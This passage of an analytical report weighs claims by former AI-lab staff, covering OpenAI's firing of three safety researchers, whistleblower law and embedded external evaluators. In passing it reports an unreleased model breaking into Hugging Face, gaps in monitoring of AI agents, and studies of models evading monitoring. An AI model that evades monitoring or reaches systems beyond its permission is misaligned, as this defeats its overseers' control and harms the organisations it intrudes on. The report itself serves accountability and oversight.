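OpenAI has been much less specific. It first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a public statement on 9 October, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In the same statement, it described "a thorough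 investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026), which it has not published.

The company also gave NPR a memo from an unnamed research leader, which it said staff had received on 7 October, the day before the three went public. The leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." This is a policy statement from an interested party, and it contains no checkable facts about the three.

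OpenAI's accusation is weak on the same four questions that weaken many whistleblowers' claims. The company has not publicly identified the policy, the information, the recipient or the date. It may have good reasons, since details could reveal the information it wants to protect. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the material in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help an attacker.

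OpenAI's comments to NPR give some support to Korbak's account of what he heard in the meeting. NPR paraphrased the company as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the case. Forlini reported that OpenAI did not link the firings to communication with METR, but Korbak was probably telling the truth about what he was told. His messages to METR may still have broken the rules.

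Balesni's explanation of OpenAI's motive has less evidence behind it. He wrote that the company fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He knows what his managers told him, but he can only infer why they dismissed him. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition that used it. Nobody has reported wider dismissals among the signatories, so support for pacing is unlikely to be the whole reason OpenAI dismissed her.

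OpenAI dismissed three people together for what the three describe as different conduct, which is suspicious. There could be an innocent explanation, since investigators looking for the source of a leak may read many people's messages and find unrelated breaches. But the search could also give managers a pretext for removing people they found inconvenient. The best evidence would be whether OpenAI dismissed other employees who had broken the same rules in similar ways, but nobody outside the company appears to know.

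### What the three asked for, and what followed

They addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, and made three recommendations:

1. Keep the public commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Preserve the ability to monitor frontier models, and don't go ahead with developments that reduce it further while safety still depends on it.
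3. Keep a culture in which staff can raise concerns inside the company and work with outside experts, with clear rules on what they may share.

None of these accuses OpenAI of breaking its safety framework. The letter is mainly a warning that the company might abandon a recent promise, and evidence of what the dismissals meant to colleagues.

OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations ("strongly", in the research leader's memo). On 22 October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its work from inside the company, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The three dismissed staff had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but so far it has not. OpenAI can still redact confidential information from the assessors'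 reports and ask for delays, so the agreements don't settle how freely its staff may talk to the assessors.

Congressman Greg Casar wrote on X that it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on a model in place until independent oversight exists. Their letter adds no evidence about why OpenAI dismissed the three. None of the three appears to have sued.

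### Would SB 53 have protected them?

Korbak and Balesni very likely count as covered employees, because they studied whether models evade monitoring and investigated a serious incident. Wang probably does too, because she worked on safety cases, although OpenAI could dispute how far a programme manager is "responsible" for assessing or managing risks.

The harder obstacle is that METR is a private organisation, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to private organisations, even when the developer has invited them in. SB 53 would not have covered Korbak's messages if they went beyond his job, but if they were part of it, he needed only for his employer to follow its own rules, not a whistleblower law. The same applies to Balesni's contacts with other companies. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an email, which is not a disclosure.

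They might still have a case if they had also raised concerns inside OpenAI. A report to a manager with authority over them would be protected if they had reasonable cause to believe it revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Suppose Balesni had told his manager that OpenAI was about to break its framework, and a court found that this contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. Citing "a pattern of misconduct" without supporting records would not be enough. None of the three has publicly described such a report. If any of them went to the Attorney General, the public would probably not know.

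Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups, though he reserved judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three. There is a good argument for his view, because an official who receives a secret has legal duties to handle it carefully, while a private group may have weak security or its own agenda, and a newspaper's purpose is to publish information. A rule that protected every disclosure to anyone interested in safety would also protect someone who gave a model's design to a competitor's researchers.

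But regulators may lack the expertise to judge a technical warning, and they can take months to act. METR knew more about the Hugging Face breach than most officials. A narrower rule could protect disclosures to evaluators the developer has already given access, provided the disclosures concern the subject they were given access to examine. That rule would have covered Korbak if he kept to the breach, but not a leak to The Information.

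### Fear among staff and the need for secrecy

The three said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are fairly well placed to hear this from friends at OpenAI, but they no longer work there, and no current employee has publicly confirmed it under their own name. As with the old exit contracts, that silence is weak evidence for or against the claim. David Robinson's criticism in The Atlantic two days after the first reports doesn't show whether current employees feel free to speak, because he had already left.

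It is still plausible. Safety staff saw OpenAI dismiss the person whose job was to talk to METR, and he says the reason was how he talked to METR. Anyone in a similar role would sensibly share less, even if the dismissal was fully justified, because his colleagues don't know which message OpenAI objected to. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar problem with a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and almost nobody else can tell who is right.

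OpenAI has real reasons to enforce confidentiality rules. Details of its infrastructure could help thieves steal a model, and executives need to be able to write emails that other staff don't read. Exempting safety researchers from these rules would be dangerous because they often see the most sensitive material. A company that never enforced its rules against them would also find it harder to give outside evaluators access.

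These interests justify strict rules, but not leaving people unsure what the rules are. OpenAI says its policies were "clear", while the three say the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation in real time. Both could be right if the general policy was clear and the arrangements for METR were not. OpenAI could let others check this by releasing the instructions Korbak received before he sent the messages.

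OpenAI could also give each of the three the details in writing, as Balesni has invited it to. This would reveal nothing new to them, since they already know whatever secrets they allegedly mishandled. For the staff who remain, OpenAI could publish anonymised examples of what they may and may not tell an evaluator. It has agreed with the recommendation to make such rules clear, and doing so would reduce the fear while putting very little confidential information at risk.

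## How the claims compare

The table covers the main claims by former staff and by the anonymous insiders whom newspapers quoted.

| Claim | Kind of allegation | Commitment cited | Speaker's access | Specificity | Best corroboration | Company's reply | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reached users in India before review (Kokotajlo) | Skipped review | Internal Microsoft and OpenAI procedure | Second-hand | High | Microsoft's confirmation that it used GPT-4 | Denial, later reversed | Missed review very likely |
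| Altman misinformed the board about safety processes (Toner) | Misreported review | None published | First-hand for what he said | Low at first, later fairly high | McCauley's sworn answer | General denial | Probably true once, unproven as a pattern |
| Superalignment lacked compute (Leike, anonymous colleagues) | Too few resources | The 20% pledge of 2023 | First-hand for Leike | Medium | Several colleagues | No direct answer | Shortage very likely, breach more likely than not |
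| GPT-4o's tests took a week (anonymous) | Rushed testing | Preparedness Framework | Unclear | High | Concession by a Preparedness team member | "Didn't cut corners" | Rush almost certain, unfinished tests unproven |
| Testing fell from months to days (anonymous) | Rushed testing | None | Mixed | Medium | METR and system cards | Testing became more efficient | Largely right, no breach shown |
| OpenAI tested earlier versions of models (an unnamed former employee) | Incomplete testing | None | Unclear | High | OpenAI's system cards | Versions nearly identical | Practice confirmed, breach unproven |
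| OpenAI dropped a fine-tuning rule without listing the change (Adler) | Quiet change | Preparedness Framework | Public documents | Very high | The two texts | None reported | Confirmed, though OpenAI narrowed the rule |
| OpenAI was abandoning nonprofit control (twelve former staff) | Broken assurance | OpenAI's charter | Mixed | Mixed | OpenAI's own documents | The nonprofit would survive | Plan revised, no skipped test alleged |
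| Developers are too careless (Coxon, Robinson) | Culture | None | First-hand but partial | Low | Colleagues' fears, admitted incidents | Practices keep improving | Unresolved |
| xAI had "zero safety" (anonymous) | Abandoned safety work | None | Unknown | Low | A second anonymous source | Safety is everyone's job | False if literal, weaker version plausible |
| OpenAI dismissed staff for prioritizing safety (Balesni) | Retaliation | None | First-hand for what managers told him | Medium | OpenAI's partial confirmation about METR | They mishandled information | Motive unresolved |

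### Narrow claims and broad ones

Five of these claims concern a particular test, review or rule: the India deployment, GPT-4o's week of tests, the shorter testing times, the testing of earlier versions and the fine-tuning rule. All five were at least partly right. The other three concern resources or culture, and only the one about compute has held up well. If the kind of claim made no difference, there would be about an 11% chance that the two claims that haven't held up well would both be in this group of three. Eight hand-picked claims can't support a statistical conclusion, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

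Much of the difference between the claims probably comes from how easy they are to check. Robinson's statement that OpenAI's culture is broken is harder to refute than Adler's claim was, so it hasn't been tested. The compute complaint fits this explanation, because OpenAI had put a number on its promise.

Narrow claims may also be more accurate because the people making them expect someone to check. A person who cites a public rule will usually look it up first. Specific allegations have often been checked before publication too, since an editor is likely to want a second source for an allegation about a particular launch but can print a named person's opinion of a company's culture without one.

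The evidence for the five narrow claims is much stronger on what happened than on whether it broke a commitment. A breach is very likely only in the India case, and the rule there was an internal procedure. In the others, the companies had promised less than readers assumed, or had kept the right to decide what their promises covered.

### What research on other industries offers

The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* from NAVEX, which sells internal reporting systems, has the largest sample, with 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators found that 44% of the allegations they resolved were correct or partly correct. The rate was 50% for reports from people who gave their names and 34% for anonymous ones. These rates leave out cases in which investigators had too little information to decide.

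Rates for particular kinds of allegation, pooled across all the organisations, vary widely:

| Kind of allegation | Share substantiated |
|---|---|
| Data privacy | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% |
| Workplace civility | 48% |
| Accounting and auditing | 46% |
| Bribery and corruption | 40% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

Whether misconduct leaves evidence that investigators can find seems to matter more than whether the allegation is concrete. The top and bottom of this list suggest that investigators substantiate concrete allegations more often than ones about how people treat each other, even when they can read internal files. But they substantiated bribery, which is also concrete, less often than incivility. A likely reason is that people who pay bribes hide the evidence, while colleagues can often confirm that a manager shouted at someone. To prove retaliation,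 an investigator has to show why a manager acted, which is also the unresolved question about OpenAI's dismissals in October.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) provide a different kind of evidence in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a study of all reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19% of the frauds, ahead of industry regulators (16%), the media and auditors (14% each) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (6%). In a later version of the study, employees revealed 17% of 216 cases, or about 37 frauds, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

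This figure is the share of discovered frauds that employees brought to light, not the share of whistleblowers who are right. The researchers started from known frauds, so their sample contains no false accusations, and nobody can calculate from it how many employees accused an innocent company. The figure does show that insiders find things official watchdogs miss, which is a good reason to investigate what they say.

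*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms whose staff used the systems actively had fewer government fines and lawsuits (as summarized by Boise State University, 2026). In an article for NAVEX, which supplied the data, Welch added that firms with more internal reports were also reported to regulators less often. These are correlations, and well-run firms may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws. Still, they suggest that a large number of internal complaints is not a sign of a bad company. The same inference doesn't apply to public complaints, because people may go public after internal channels have failed them.

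These figures are a poor guide to claims by former AI staff. Most hotline reports are about ordinary workplace matters, and the employer decides whether each one is substantiated. Substantiation rates also range from 8% to 83% across organisations, even leaving out the top and bottom tenths. The lower rate for anonymous reports doesn't carry over to newspaper sources, because a reporter normally knows who the source is and can ask more questions. And anyone with a grievance can file a hotline report in a few minutes, whereas the few dozen people who publicly criticized frontier developers often gave something up to do so. The 44% is useful mainly as evidence against two extreme assumptions, that insiders are nearly always right and that they are nearly always acting on a grudge.

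### Updating on a single claim

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer's framework requires a certain test before release, and someone alleges that the developer released a model before the test had finished. Before hearing any evidence, a reader puts the chance that this is true at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. For each new piece of evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it if the allegation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the allegation is false.

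| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Multiplies odds by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A former tester says the test was unfinished | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |
| Her friend repeats what she told him | 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 42% |
| The company's own log shows the test ending after release | 50% | 1% | 50 | 97% |

The friend's account adds almost no evidence because he believes the tester and would repeat her story whether or not it was true. A reader who mistook him for an independent witness would multiply the odds by six again and reach a probability of 80%. The log is strong evidence because a company would very rarely hold a record that wrongly showed it breaking its own rule. Even if the allegation is true, the chance of seeing the log is only 50%, because the company might never release it.

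A more sceptical reader who started at 2% would reach 12% after hearing both people and 87% after seeing the log. The two readers' estimates would still be far apart after the testimony, but much closer once both had seen the log.

The 44% in the hotline data is the chance that an allegation is right once someone has made it, so starting from that figure and then multiplying by six for the tester's statement would count her complaint twice.

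The friend's account is weak here only because the tester has already spoken. If the tester had stayed silent, the friend's account would be the first sign that anything was wrong. Welch (2021) warns companies against rules of thumb for discounting reports, such as discounting those that are second-hand. Kokotajlo's allegation about India was second-hand, and Microsoft eventually confirmed its most disputed part.

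Even the 97% is only the probability that the event happened. If the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the framework covered this model, the probability of a breach is 0.97 × 0.7, or about 68%. Test logs can't raise the 70%, because it depends on what the rule meant. This is why so many claims in the comparison are well supported about what happened but don't prove a breach.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

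Almost all the claims concern OpenAI. It may well have been more careless than its competitors, but other factors would also lead to more claims against it. Many of its safety staff left in 2024. Musk's lawsuit forced its executives and former directors to testify, and no comparable case has produced such testimony about Google DeepMind or Meta. OpenAI also attracts more press attention than most developers. It made unusually specific promises, such as the 20% pledge, and it is easier for former staff to say that a specific promise was broken than a vague one.

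The number of people who leave a developer can alone strongly affect whether the public hears about a breach. Suppose two developers break the same rule and each departing safety researcher has a 5% chance of saying so. If 40 leave the first company and five leave the second, the chance that at least one speaks is 87% at the first and 23% at the second, so the public would probably hear about only one of the breaches.

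Former staff who watched a company run all its tests on time have little reason to say so publicly, which tends to make critics overrepresented among those who speak. The exit contracts had the opposite effect by keeping some critics quiet, and nobody knows which effect was larger. The share of public statements that criticize a company is therefore a poor estimate of the share of its former staff who think it broke its promises.

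The silence from Google DeepMind and Meta is similarly weak evidence that they kept their safety commitments. Both companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for an outside exercise in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The exercise assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. A good result would be reassuring about those agents, but it wouldn't show that either company had followed its safety framework.

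### Motives

Several of the critics had a financial reason to keep quiet. Markov still held OpenAI equity when he accused Altman of lying, Kokotajlo expected to lose his, and Coxon left before his Anthropic equity vested. In some of the fraud cases, by contrast, whistleblowers stood to gain money, but even that motive doesn't make an allegation likely to be false. Dyck and colleagues found that monetary incentives help explain why employees blow the whistle, and that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detection without producing more frivolous suits.

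Jobs at competitors are a better reason for caution. Leike and Markov went to Anthropic, and Murati and Sutskever founded companies that compete with OpenAI. But a safety researcher who thinks their employer is careless will look for one that seems more careful, so the complaint may have led to the new job. A complaint is more credible if the person made it before leaving. The New Yorker reported that Leike raised the compute shortage with Murati while both still worked at OpenAI, so he probably didn't invent it to please his next employer.

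Some former staff have also made careers out of warning about AI. Kokotajlo runs a forecasting nonprofit, and Adler writes publicly about AI safety. They gain readers and influence when people take their warnings seriously, and withdrawing one would be embarrassing. Dyck and colleagues found that reputation was generally a weak incentive for exposing fraud, except for journalists in large cases. If that holds here, the reporters had more to gain from a dramatic version of events than their sources did.

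Companies have more at stake than any single critic. Admitting that they broke a commitment can drive away customers, recruits and investors, and California can now fine them for not following their own frameworks. They usually answered these claims with general statements about how seriously they take safety. Some replies were more specific. Microsoft flatly denied using GPT-4 in India, which was wrong, and OpenAI said GPT-4o was only a medium risk for persuasion, which fits the results it published.

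A company may reply vaguely for innocent reasons, such as following a lawyer's advice or protecting a former employee's privacy. But if it could easily settle the dispute by releasing one dated record and doesn't, that slightly favours the critic.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Most of the claims lack an independent witness, but the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI let in during late 2026 might provide one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model can't show whether a company's monitoring covers all the places it uses that model. Someone working inside the company can find out. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to embed outside evaluators who would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful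 Check On Anthropic?*, 2026).

Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-like access the next month, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The earlier terms were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have blocked their review altogether, though it didn't redact anything.

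METR had already found problems that a former employee could hardly have proved without leaking documents. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also judged the report's evidence inadequate, though it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic was less certain and called a speed-up of more than two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Comparing a company's private and public wording would be very useful for testing claims that the company had quietly reinterpreted a policy.

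But readers often can't check the evaluators' evidence. METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and conducting about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) had counted only five redactions and thought lifting them would add little to public understanding.

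A UK parliamentary committee asked about the November redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Because others cannot see the documents, METR's published conclusion counts as testimony from an independent witness, the third rung of the ladder, and not as documentary evidence.

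The arrangements at OpenAI are narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of model alignment. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

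Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

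Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If a tester told Apollo that a required test was unfinished at launch, Apollo would need the test log or OpenAI's attestation before it could report this. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had refused to attest to something, but readers would learn little from that because companies can refuse for many reasons.

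The four assignments at OpenAI, as OpenAI and its assessors describe them, cover how models behave, how OpenAI trains and tests them, and whether its monitoring works. None is to check whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework. An assessor might come across a breach, but is unlikely to go back through the 2023 compute budgets or the GPT-4o test records.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's September promise of employee-like access. This complaint is easy to check, and Transluce supports it by describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can fairly answer that the programme is only a pilot, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

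SE Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. But it still found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which suggests that these ties don't prevent it from criticizing the company. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator who needs a company's permission to stay has a reason to avoid the most important disputes.

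These assessments may be most useful to OpenAI's board. Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with it directly. The directors will then have an account of at least some safety work that doesn't come from the chief executive.
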